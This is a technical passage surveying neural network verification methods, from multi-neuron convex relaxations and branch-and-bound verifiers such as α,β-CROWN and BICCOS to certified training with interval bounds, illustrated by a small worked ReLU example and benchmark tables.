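Methods can also pass the limit while relaxing one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) does this by treating a neuron's output as a function of all its inputs, instead of first combining them into the single number z.

In the small example, r1 = max(0, x1 + x2). Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, neither 0 nor x1 + x2 can exceed 1 + x2. The same argument with the inputs swapped gives a second bound:

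r1 ≤ 1 + x2

r1 ≤ 1 + x1

The upper side of the triangle, r1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of these two bounds, so it is weaker. The second neuron satisfies r2 ≤ 1 − x2, and adding this to r1 ≤ 1 + x2 gives y ≤ 2, which is again the true maximum.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive all such inequalities for any ReLU whose inputs lie in a box, and prove that these inequalities describe the tightest convex relaxation of that neuron. The drawback is that the number of inequalities for a neuron with d inputs can reach ⌈d/2⌉ times the binomial coefficient "d choose ⌈d/2⌉". This is 2 for the neurons in the example, but about 5 × 10³⁰ for a neuron with 100 inputs.

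A verifier needs only a few of them. It can solve the linear program with triangles, look for the inequality that the solution violates most, add it and solve again. Suppose the first solution in the example is x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and r1 = r2 = 1.5. The most violated inequalities are r1 ≤ 1 + x2 and r2 ≤ 1 − x2, and adding them lowers the maximum from 3 to 2. Finding the most violated inequality for a neuron takes time proportional to the number of inputs to that neuron.

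Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this idea. OptC2V adds inequalities to the linear program in three rounds. FastC2V starts with DeepPoly's backward substitution, then replaces some of the upper lines with tighter inequalities and substitutes again. They tested both on the first 1,000 test images, leaving out misclassified ones. The table gives the number of images proven robust, with the average time per image in brackets:

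| Method | MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | MNIST, large convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57.2 s) | 691 (16.3 s) | 390 (15.3 s) |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 (50.5 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (24.9 s) | 373 (38.1 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
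| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 736 | 399 |
| No counterexample found | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

The third row is the limit that Salman and colleagues identified. FastC2V beats it on three of these four networks and is up to 49 times faster. The kPoly results are from the kPoly paper, which gives average times of 40 seconds to 8 minutes on different hardware.

The last row counts the images for which a PGD attack found no counterexample. On the two fully connected networks, even the best method proves only 52% to 58% of these images. Better relaxations still leave many images undecided, though some of these may have counterexamples that the attack missed. The large convolutional network, which was trained with DiffAI, is the exception, with 771 of 831 images proven.

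The added inequalities are cutting planes, constraints that remove false solutions but no true ones. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) derive other cutting planes during a search.

### Joint bounds for only a few neurons

Relaxing many groups of neurons can take so long that the tighter bounds aren't worth the extra time. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore bound just two or three neurons from one layer jointly and use DeepPoly for the rest. They choose these neurons by adapting a score that branch and bound uses to decide which neuron to split.

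They then bound sums and differences of the neurons' gaps from their relaxation lines. In the small example, the upper lines have slope ½, and one of these bounds has the form

(r1 − z1/2) + (r2 − z2/2) ≤ t.

Bounding each neuron separately gives t = 2. The joint method takes the largest value over the four combinations of active and inactive neurons. Since z1/2 + z2/2 = x1, the left side is y − x1, which equals x1, x2, −x2 or −x1 in the four cases. None of these exceeds 1, so t = 1 and y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

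Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that succeeded Reluplex. They tested it on 344 local robustness queries about MNIST networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons, allowing almost four hours per query. Only the initial bounds differed between the versions:

| Initial bounds | Queries solved | Average time for solved queries (s) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 |
| Joint bounds for a few neurons | 301 | 619 |
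| Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 |

The increase from 202 to 301 is large, but the average times are hard to compare because each version solved a different set of queries. DeepPoly alone was faster on many easy queries. The version with joint bounds for nearly all neurons did best on one network with softmax activations, where it solved all 36 queries and the partial method solved 29. Shmuel and Katz wrote that version themselves and did not test against kPoly or PRIMA, so the results don't show that partial relaxation is better than those tools.

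### What relaxations can express exactly

A loose bound can also be due to the way a network computes its function. Suppose the small example had one more ReLU and returned

y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y).

Since y never exceeds 2 on the square, y′ equals y there. Interval arithmetic still gives 0 to 4 for y. It then gives −2 to 2 for 2 − y, 0 to 2 after the ReLU, and 0 to 2 for y′, which is its exact range.

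Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved a much more general result. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ, and interval arithmetic on that network gives output ranges with an error of at most δ for every box of inputs in the region. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a broad class of other activations.

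These theorems prove that a suitable network exists, but they don't make interval arithmetic precise on a network that has already been trained. Replacing y with y′ in the example doesn't help a verifier, because the verifier would first have to prove that y ≤ 2, which is harder than proving the original bound, y ≤ 2.5.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. This is compatible with the approximation theorem, which allows a different network for each function and each δ. Once the network is fixed, some properties hold by too small a margin for interval arithmetic to prove them.

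Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) found in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that, with tighter relaxations, more functions of one input can be represented by a network with exact bounds. But for a simple class of functions of several inputs, those that are convex, monotone and piecewise linear, no ReLU network gives exact bounds, even with the triangle relaxation.

Joint relaxations do not remove the problem entirely. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that they have a limit of their own, which they call a universal convex barrier. A network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows how a joint relaxation can fail:

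a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(−x)

v = a − ReLU(a − b)

The output v is the smaller of a and b, which is always 0 because a and b are never both positive. But the joint hull of a and b also contains the point a = b = ½, midway between their values at x = −1 and x = 1. A verifier that passes this hull to the next layer has to allow v = ½. A joint hull of the whole network would avoid this, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that computing it is no easier than the original problem.

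Mao and colleagues found two ways to make joint relaxations exact. One is to add a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLUs to the network, which doesn't work for one-neuron relaxations. Verification is still hard in general, so unless P = NP, either designing the extra neurons or computing the joint relaxation must sometimes take more than polynomial time.

The other way is to divide the input region into convex parts and relax the network separately on each. In the last example, dividing the region at x = 0 is enough, because every ReLU is then linear on each half and v is exactly 0. One-neuron relaxations can also become exact this way, but they may need more parts.

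## Branch and bound joins the two approaches, 2018 to 2026

Dividing a problem tightens its relaxation, so a verifier can start with a fast, incomplete method and divide the problem only where the bound is inconclusive. This method, called branch and bound, dates from 1960 and is the standard way to solve integer programs.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, preprint 2017, conference publication 2018) showed that several complete verifiers already used branch and bound, although their designers had described them in other terms. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to image classifiers.

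### One algorithm with three choices

To prove that an output never exceeds a limit, branch and bound keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole problem.

1. Take a case from the list. If the list is empty, the property holds.
2. Run the network on a few inputs from this case. If any output exceeds the limit, that input is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. Use a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the output for this case. If the bound is within the limit, discard the case.
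4. Otherwise, split the case into smaller ones that cover it, add them to the list and return to step 1.

The designer of a verifier has to choose which case to take next, how to bound it and how to split it. Most early verifiers simply worked through the open cases without ranking them. They differed mainly in the other two choices:

| Verifier | Bound for each case | What it splits | How it chooses the split |
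|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u | Neurons | Neurons it has repaired too often |
| Planet (Ehlers) | Triangle relaxation | Neurons | No ranking |
| MILP solver | Linear program with fractional binary variables | Binary variables, one per unstable neuron | The solver's own rules |
| ReluVal | Linear functions of the inputs, passed through the layers | Inputs | Estimated influence on the output, from gradients |
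| Neurify | Linear program | Neurons | Scores from gradients |

Reluplex's repairs fit step 2 because they are a way of looking for a counterexample. Its relaxation is looser than Planet's because it replaces the triangle's sloping upper side with the flat limit r ≤ u. In the small example, this gives a first bound of 4 instead of 3.

### The small example as a search

With triangles as the relaxation, the proof of y ≤ 2.5 needs the same five linear programs as a MILP solver's:

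| Case | Bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 3 | Split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 2 | Discard |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 3 | Split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 2 | Discard |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2 | Discard |

If z1 ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x1 + x2, but the triangle for the second neuron still allows an output of 1 at the input (1, 1), where the true output is 0. The bound therefore stays at 3 until the verifier also splits on z2.

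Splitting the inputs also works. If x1 is between −1 and 0, both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 1, and the triangles give y ≤ 4/3. If x1 is between 0 and 1, they give y ≤ 8/3, which is still too high. Halving this second range gives y ≤ 1.8 for x1 between 0 and 0.5, and y ≤ 2.4 for x1 between 0.5 and 1. This completes the proof, although both neurons are still unstable in all three remaining boxes. Splitting helps because a smaller box gives tighter values for l and u, which shrinks the triangles.

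The two kinds of split are complete under different conditions. A verifier that splits neurons eventually fixes the state of every neuron, and a linear program then gives the exact answer.

Input splits have no such end point. Suppose the property were y ≤ 2, which is only just true. In any box that contains the corner (1, 1) and has some width in both directions, z2 takes both positive and negative values. The triangle for the second neuron therefore puts the bound slightly above 2, however small the box is. This makes input splitting with triangles complete only for properties that hold with some margin. Bunel and colleagues avoid endless searches by stopping when the upper and lower bounds are within a small tolerance of each other.

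### When to split inputs and when to split neurons

Input splits have two practical advantages. Each new case is an ordinary box, so its constraints cannot contradict each other. The smaller box also improves the bounds in every layer, whereas a split on a neuron does little to improve the bounds in earlier layers.

When input ranges are split, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of a collision-avoidance network's five inputs once gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes. Doing the same for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image gives 2⁷⁸⁴. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only neuron splits for this reason.

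Bunel and colleagues tested both kinds on 188 properties of the collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of two hours on one processor core. Their best verifier, BaBSB, splits inputs. It estimates the result of halving each input with Wong and Kolter's fast bound, then picks the input whose worse half has the best bound. BaBSB answered 98.40% of the properties within one hour, while Reluplex answered 79.26% in two hours. BaBSB reached Reluplex's percentage in about a hundredth of the time. The difference may partly come from the linear programming software, since BaBSB used Gurobi and Reluplex used GLPK, which is probably slower.

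Changing one part at a time showed where the rest of the improvement came from. When the verifier always halved the longest side of the box, it needed about ten times as many cases. Splitting on the first unstable neuron instead made little further difference. But this version, reluBaB, was still much better than Planet, which uses the same kind of split and the same triangles, because reluBaB recalculates l and u for every case, while Planet builds its relaxation only once.

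This recalculation is slow. On a sample of 20 properties, the average time per case was 1.69 seconds for reluBaB, 0.30 seconds for Reluplex and 0.0015 seconds for Planet. The tighter bounds justified the extra time because they left far fewer cases to check.

The methods compared differently on image classifiers. Bunel and colleagues tested them on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained with Wong and Kolter's method. They first selected properties that a MILP solver could decide within 100 seconds. Within the same limit, reluBaB, Planet, Reluplex and Neurify decided none of them, and BaBSB decided only some. A single linear program took more than two seconds on this network, so there was no time to recalculate every l and u by linear programming.

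Their new verifier, BaBSR, did better by using looser bounds. It calculates l and u with interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's method, and solves only one linear program per case. This usually means more cases, but BaBSR clearly beat the MILP solver on this network. On a smaller version with 1,226 ReLUs, it was ahead on easy properties and slightly behind on the hardest ones.

Which method works best depends on more than the number of inputs. On 81 synthetic problems with at most 25 inputs and highly correlated neurons within each layer, the MILP solver performed best and the input-splitting verifiers performed worst.

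### Choosing a neuron

An image classifier can have hundreds of unstable neurons, and a poor choice of split doubles the number of cases for almost no gain. BaBSR scores every neuron by how much its relaxation loosens the bound. For a neuron with no constant term, the score is

v · (−u·l)/(u − l),

where v is the value that reaches the neuron in Wong and Kolter's backward pass. The score is zero if v is negative. One backward pass gives the scores of all the neurons, so choosing a split takes little time.

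In the small example, v = 1, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so each has a score of 1. Together, these scores contribute 2 to the bound y ≤ 3, and x1 contributes the other 1. If l were −0.1 instead, the triangle would be very thin, so the score would be about 0.095 and a split would gain little.

The score ignores how a split affects other neurons, which makes it unreliable when neurons are strongly correlated. Bunel and colleagues also suspect that the score becomes less useful after many splits. This could explain why BaBSR fell behind on the hardest properties of the smaller MNIST network, where linear programs were fast enough to allow a much deeper search.

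Later methods spend more time choosing each split. Filtered smart branching makes a shortlist using a score that takes little computation, then computes quick bounds for the two cases that each shortlisted split would create. Jingyue Lu and M. Pawan Kumar trained a graph neural network to imitate a slower method that chooses better splits. Bunel and colleagues report some success with this approach, but note that training takes a lot of computation in advance.

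### α-CROWN: bounds on graphics processors

Solving linear programs was the main bottleneck for large networks, and standard solvers could not make good use of graphics processors. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced most of the linear programs with CROWN's backward substitution, which consists largely of matrix multiplications. A graphics processor can therefore bound many cases at once.

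CROWN's bounds are usually looser than those from a linear program because it chooses the lower slope α of each neuron by a fixed rule. Xu and colleagues' method, now known as α-CROWN, treats the slopes as variables and adjusts them by gradient steps to tighten the bound, keeping each slope between 0 and 1. In the small example, CROWN's rule gave only y ≥ −2, but the gradient steps move α from 1 towards 0, where the bound is exact. The verifier can stop at any time and still have a valid bound.

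With the best slopes, α-CROWN matches the linear program that uses the same l and u. The linear program takes l and u as fixed, but α-CROWN can also optimise the slopes that determine them, so it can do better. This is consistent with the limit that Salman and colleagues proved, which assumes the tightest l and u available from one-neuron relaxations.

Replacing the linear programs created a new problem, because bound propagation alone doesn't enforce the split constraints. Suppose the small example has a third neuron, z3 = x1 + ½, and the network's output is y − ReLU(z3). The true maximum is ½, and the aim is to prove that the output is at most 1. One case has z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 and z3 ≤ 0. No input satisfies all three conditions, because the first two require x1 ≥ 0 and the third requires x1 ≤ −½. But bound propagation reduces the output to 2·x1 in this case and maximises it over the whole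 square, which gives 2. This bound doesn't prove the property, and there are no neurons left to split.

A search that relies only on these bounds is therefore incomplete, even if it considers every combination, which earlier work had usually assumed was enough. Xu and colleagues restored completeness by calling a linear programming solver when they needed to check whether a case was feasible. They also split on several neurons at a time to keep the graphics processor busy. They report that their method ran about 30 times as fast as basic branch and bound with linear programs, and up to three times as fast as the best complete verifiers of the time.

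### β-CROWN: enforcing the splits

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) added the split constraints to bound propagation. Each split gets a multiplier β ≥ 0, which the verifier optimises in the same way as the slopes.

Take the case z1 ≤ 0 in the small example, where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on x1 + x2/2. Over the whole square, the maximum is 1.5, at (1, 1), but this input doesn't belong to the case. For every input that does, subtracting β·(x1 + x2) cannot make the expression smaller, so

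x1 + x2/2 ≤ (1 − β)·x1 + (½ − β)·x2.

The largest value of the right-hand side over the square is |1 − β| + |½ − β|:

| β | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 |

Any β between 0.5 and 1 gives a bound of 0.5, the exact maximum under the constraint, which is reached at (1, −1). A poor choice of β makes the bound loose but never invalid.

Multipliers also deal with the impossible case from the three-neuron example. With multiplier t for each of z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, and 2t for z3 ≤ 0, the upper bound on the output becomes

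2·x1 + t·z1 + t·z2 − 2t·z3 = 2·x1 − t ≤ 2 − t.

With t = 1, this proves that the output is at most 1. The bound can be made arbitrarily low because no input belongs to the case.

Once the search has split every unstable neuron, the best multipliers give the same answer as a linear program, so the method can be complete without a linear programming solver. Wang and colleagues report that it is up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after the slopes (α) and multipliers (β).

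*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* introduced MN-BaB, which instead tightens the bound for each case by relaxing several neurons jointly. In results that Zhou and colleagues collected for one CIFAR-10 network, MN-BaB had a certified accuracy of 42.5% and took 68.3 seconds per image, while β-CROWN reached 45.5% in 5.17 seconds. The MN-BaB figures come from an earlier paper with a longer time limit, so the times are only roughly comparable. The results suggest that computing bounds faster can help more than tightening them.

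### Cutting planes from an optimiser or from the search

MILP solvers tighten their linear programs by adding constraints called cutting planes. GCP-CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, takes cutting planes from a MILP solver and uses them in bound propagation, with a multiplier for each one. The solver doesn't have to finish the proof, but it does have to find useful cutting planes before time runs out, which it often can't do for large networks.

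BICCOS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, gets its cutting planes from the search. When the verifier proves the property for a case, no counterexample can have that combination of active and inactive neurons. Let a = 1 if a neuron is active and a = 0 if it is inactive. If the verifier has finished the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, every remaining counterexample must satisfy

a1 + a3 ≥ 1.

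Unlike ordinary cutting planes, this one excludes some possible states of the network, but only those for which the verifier has already proved the property.

The new constraint rarely helps in the same search tree. If the tree first splits on neuron 1, the other half of the tree has a1 = 1, and the constraint is already true there. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the constraint. It ranks the splits by how much each one improved the bound, removes some of the least helpful ones, and checks whether the proof still works. If making neuron 3 inactive is enough for the proof on its own, the constraint becomes a3 = 1, which can help throughout the tree.

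BICCOS can also build several small trees with different first splits before the main search. In the small example, one tree splits first on z1 and proves the case z1 ≤ 0, while another splits first on z2 and proves the case z2 ≤ 0. The second proof gives a2 = 1. Adding this to the first tree's open case, z1 ≥ 0, makes both neurons active, so y = 2·x1 ≤ 2 and the search ends without a second split in either tree.

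Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the method on several networks and competition benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of images or properties that each version proved:

| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS, several trees | BICCOS, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
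| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The automatic version of BICCOS decides for each problem whether to use several search trees and whether to add cutting planes from a MILP solver. The solver's cutting planes helped most on oval22 and did not help on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, whose networks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. BICCOS improved the results on those last two benchmarks by 2.5 to 3 percentage points.

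The evidence for using several trees is weak. Zhou and colleagues write that several trees significantly improve performance and cite the 54.5% for CNN-B-Adv, but that figure comes from the automatic version. Their comparison gives 52.5% with several trees and 52.0% without them. On oval22 and CIFAR-100, using several trees made the results slightly worse.

### Clipping the input region

Recalculating the bounds l and u for every case was one of the main improvements in 2017, but it is too slow for large networks. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, note that β-CROWN could in principle optimise these bounds too, but that implementations usually calculate them once and keep them. Their method updates the bounds with much less computation by using linear constraints the verifier already has.

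One version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box of inputs. In the small example, the first bound is y ≤ x1 + 2, so any counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 must have x1 > 0.5. The verifier can discard the rest of the square. On the remaining box, z1 and z2 lie between −0.5 and 2, and the triangles give

y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without splitting anything.

After clipping the box, the verifier applies each neuron's stored linear bounds to the new box instead of propagating bounds through the network again. For one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that this update takes 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full pass.

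The other version, complete clipping, keeps the exact constraint instead of enclosing what is left in a box. To maximise a·x + c over a box with centre x₀ and half-widths εⱼ, under the constraint g·x + h ≤ 0, it finds the β ≥ 0 that minimises

(a − β·g)·x₀ + Σ|aⱼ − β·gⱼ|·εⱼ + c − β·h.

This expression is piecewise linear in β, and its pieces meet where some aⱼ − β·gⱼ is zero, which in the earlier example happens at β = 0.5 and β = 1. The minimum is at one of these points or at β = 0, so sorting the points is enough to find it. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time, which gives a valid bound but not always the best one.

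On a graphics processor, a round of these updates took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, which the researchers stopped after ten steps. The average errors were similar. Zhou and colleagues report that clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% in their best result.

### Learning from conflicts

Like other SMT solvers, Reluplex and Planet already learned from contradictions. NeuralSAT, by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and colleagues, builds the whole search around this idea. A SAT solver chooses which neurons are active, and a separate part of the program uses relaxations to check whether those choices allow a counterexample. If they don't, NeuralSAT learns a rule such as "neuron 1 or neuron 3 must be active" and uses it to avoid the same conflict elsewhere in the search.

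The rule is equivalent to a1 + a3 ≥ 1, but the two methods use it differently. NeuralSAT applies the rule when the search makes neuron 1 inactive, because neuron 3 must then be active. BICCOS also includes the inequality in the relaxation, so it can tighten a bound before the search has split either neuron. Zhou and colleagues see this as an advantage of their method, but they note that a verifier could turn learned rules into cutting planes, so the two approaches are compatible.

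In 2024, Haoze Wu and colleagues described Marabou 2.0, a later version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Like other branch-and-bound verifiers, it depends on good bounds before it starts to split the problem, as Shmuel and Katz's experiments with Marabou showed.

### Functions that never become linear

Bunel and colleagues noted that branch and bound works for any network that has a suitable bounding method, not only for ReLU networks. GenBaB, by Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, applies it to smooth activations and to operations such as multiplication. It splits the range of a neuron's input at a chosen point and draws new lines above and below the function on each side.

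For z between −2 and 2, the lowest straight line that stays above the function z² is the constant 4, which is 4 too high at z = 0. Splitting the interval at 0 gives the upper lines −2z on the left and 2z on the right, and reduces the largest error to 1. Each further halving of the intervals divides the error by four but never makes it zero.

GenBaB calculates good split points in advance for each kind of function and stores them in a table, because the best place to split is not always zero or the midpoint. During the search, it uses linear bounds it has already computed to estimate which split would help most.

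Splitting never makes a curved function exactly linear, so GenBaB is incomplete in the same way as input splitting. It can prove a property that holds with some margin, but may search forever if the output exactly reaches the limit.

### What a timeout leaves

At any point in the search, the largest upper bound among the cases that have not been split further, including those already discarded, is a valid bound for the whole problem. In the small example, a verifier that stops after the first split has proved only y ≤ 3, because one case still has that bound. It must return "unknown" for y ≤ 2.5, as an incomplete method based on triangles would. BICCOS returns "unknown" in this situation, and Wang and colleagues present early stopping as a useful way to run β-CROWN as an incomplete verifier.

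Completeness depends on being able to split every unstable neuron, which is rarely possible in practice. A verifier that bounds 10,000 cases per second can check two million in 200 seconds, enough to try every combination of states for about 20 neurons. With 100 unstable neurons, it can finish only if the bounds let it discard most branches long before every neuron is fixed.

Extra time helps less and less when the bounds are loose, because if every open case needs another split, doubling the time adds only one level to the tree. Properties with small margins are the hardest, because the bounds have to be very close to the true maximum before the verifier can discard a case. Bunel and colleagues varied the margin on small synthetic problems and found that nearly all the verifiers slowed down on the same problems.

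## Networks trained to be provable, and probabilistic guarantees, 2018 to 2026

Branch and bound is slow when a network has many unstable neurons and loose bounds. Both depend on the network's weights, so one response is to train networks that are easier to verify. Another is to accept a different guarantee, such as one that holds only with a stated probability.

### Training on a worst-case bound

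Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on the training examples. For a classifier, the usual choice is cross-entropy. If mⱼ is the correct class's margin over a wrong class j, the cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)).

To train for robustness, one would like to minimise the largest loss in the region around each training image. Computing that loss exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack, which may be too low. Certified training uses an upper bound instead. It computes a lower bound bⱼ on each margin over the whole region and minimises

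log(1 + Σ exp(−bⱼ)).

A smaller margin means a larger loss, so this loss is never less than the true worst case. If it is below log 2, every bⱼ is positive, which proves that the network is robust around that image.

The small example becomes a classifier if "alarm" has the score y and "no alarm" has a fixed score of 2.5. Suppose "no alarm" is correct on the whole square:

| How the worst margin is estimated | Margin | Loss |
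|---|---|---|
| Attack that reaches only y = 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| True maximum, y = 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Triangle relaxation, y ≤ 3 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Interval arithmetic, y ≤ 4 | −1.5 | 1.70 |

Training can reduce the last two losses by changing the weights. Suppose it changes the weight of x2 so that z1 = x1 + w·x2 and z2 = x1 − w·x2. For any w between 0 and 1, the true maximum of y is still 2, but the triangle bound is 2 + w and the interval bound is 2 + 2w. Reducing w from 1 to 0.25 therefore lets interval arithmetic prove y ≤ 2.5. This makes the network easier to verify but doesn't improve its true worst case. It also makes the network less sensitive to x2, which reduces accuracy if x2 matters for the task.

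Wong and Kolter trained networks on their dual bound in this way. In 2018, Sven Gowal and colleagues used interval arithmetic, a method now called IBP training (interval bound propagation). According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, it was unstable unless ε grew slowly from zero over hundreds of passes through the training data. Gowal and colleagues also mixed the two losses:

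κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss from interval bounds),

with κ falling from 1 to 0 as ε grew. Later work shortened the process. CROWN-IBP, published by Huan Zhang and colleagues in 2020, uses interval arithmetic for the hidden layers and CROWN's backward substitution for the output, then gradually switches to intervals alone. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues added a special choice of starting weights and a penalty that keeps the intervals from growing too fast.

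### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In the small example, triangles prove y ≤ 2.5 once w falls to 0.5, while intervals need w = 0.25. Tighter bounds should therefore require less distortion of the network and lead to better results. In practice, the opposite often happens. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations at ε = 0.3:

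| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Images proven robust |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN for the output, intervals for hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network by adding up the shares of images each relaxation could prove robust at increasing values of ε. hBox passes linear functions through the network but replaces each unstable neuron with a constant range.

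Training with hBox gave a worse network than training with interval arithmetic, and the optimiser must be part of the problem. hBox is always at least as tight as interval arithmetic, so it can prove everything interval arithmetic can prove about any given network. The best possible weights for hBox must therefore be at least as good, but gradient steps evidently failed to find them.

Jovanović and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that some relaxations make the loss discontinuous. CROWN, for example, switches a neuron's lower slope from 0 to 1 when u exceeds −l. If l = −1 and u = 0.99, the slope is 0 and the neuron's lower bound is 0. If u rises to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the loss jump, and the gradient before the jump does not reflect it. hBox has a similar jump when a stable neuron becomes unstable.

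The second reason is sensitivity, meaning how curved the loss is as a function of the weights. With interval arithmetic, the output bound is linear in any single weight until some sign changes. Fast-Lin and DeepZ have no jumps, but they multiply by slopes u/(u − l), where u and l depend on the weights of earlier layers. The gradient then approximates less accurately how the loss changes when many weights change at once.

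These properties are consistent with the results, but they are hard to test separately because when Jovanović and colleagues modified relaxations to improve one property, they often made another worse. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also attributes the success of loose relaxations to their smoothness and continuity.

### Combining attacks with interval bounds

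Interval training makes networks easy to verify but greatly reduces their accuracy on ordinary inputs. Newer methods use the bounds less strictly during training and leave more of the proof to branch and bound afterward.

SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues published in 2023, applies interval arithmetic to only a small part of the input region. It uses an adversarial attack to choose the centre of a smaller box, whose width is a fraction τ of the full width. In the small example, if τ = 0.2 and the box is centred at (0.8, 0), both neurons lie between 0.4 and 1.2. The interval bound is then y ≤ 2.4, compared with y ≤ 4 for the whole square. This bound is useful for training, but it proves nothing about the whole square because it covers only the smaller box.

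MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, adds two losses:

α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss from an attack).

With α = 0.1 and an attack that finds the true maximum, the loss in the small example is 0.1 × 1.70 + 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.60. CC-IBP, from the same group, averages the margins before computing the loss, so the margin is 0.1 × (−1.5) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. De Palma calls such losses expressive because changing α moves them continuously from adversarial training to interval training.

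Networks trained this way often need a complete verifier. Kaulen and colleagues list results for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. Switching from incomplete verification to branch and bound raised its certified accuracy from 51.35% to 63.24% at ε = 2/255, but only from 34.64% to 35.44% at ε = 8/255.

### Accuracy in 2026

The weight given to the bounds sets the trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. Earlier papers usually reported one point on this trade-off, which made methods hard to compare. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 combinations of training settings for each method and benchmark. They kept each combination if no other was better on one measure without being worse on the other.

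For each method, the table shows one of their results next to an earlier published result. Each pair gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Benchmark | Method | Earlier result | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 71.40 / 55.54 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 76.78 / 59.86 |
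| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 81.96 / 64.11 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 79.95 / 63.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 52.59 / 35.09 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 55.11 / 33.77 |
| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
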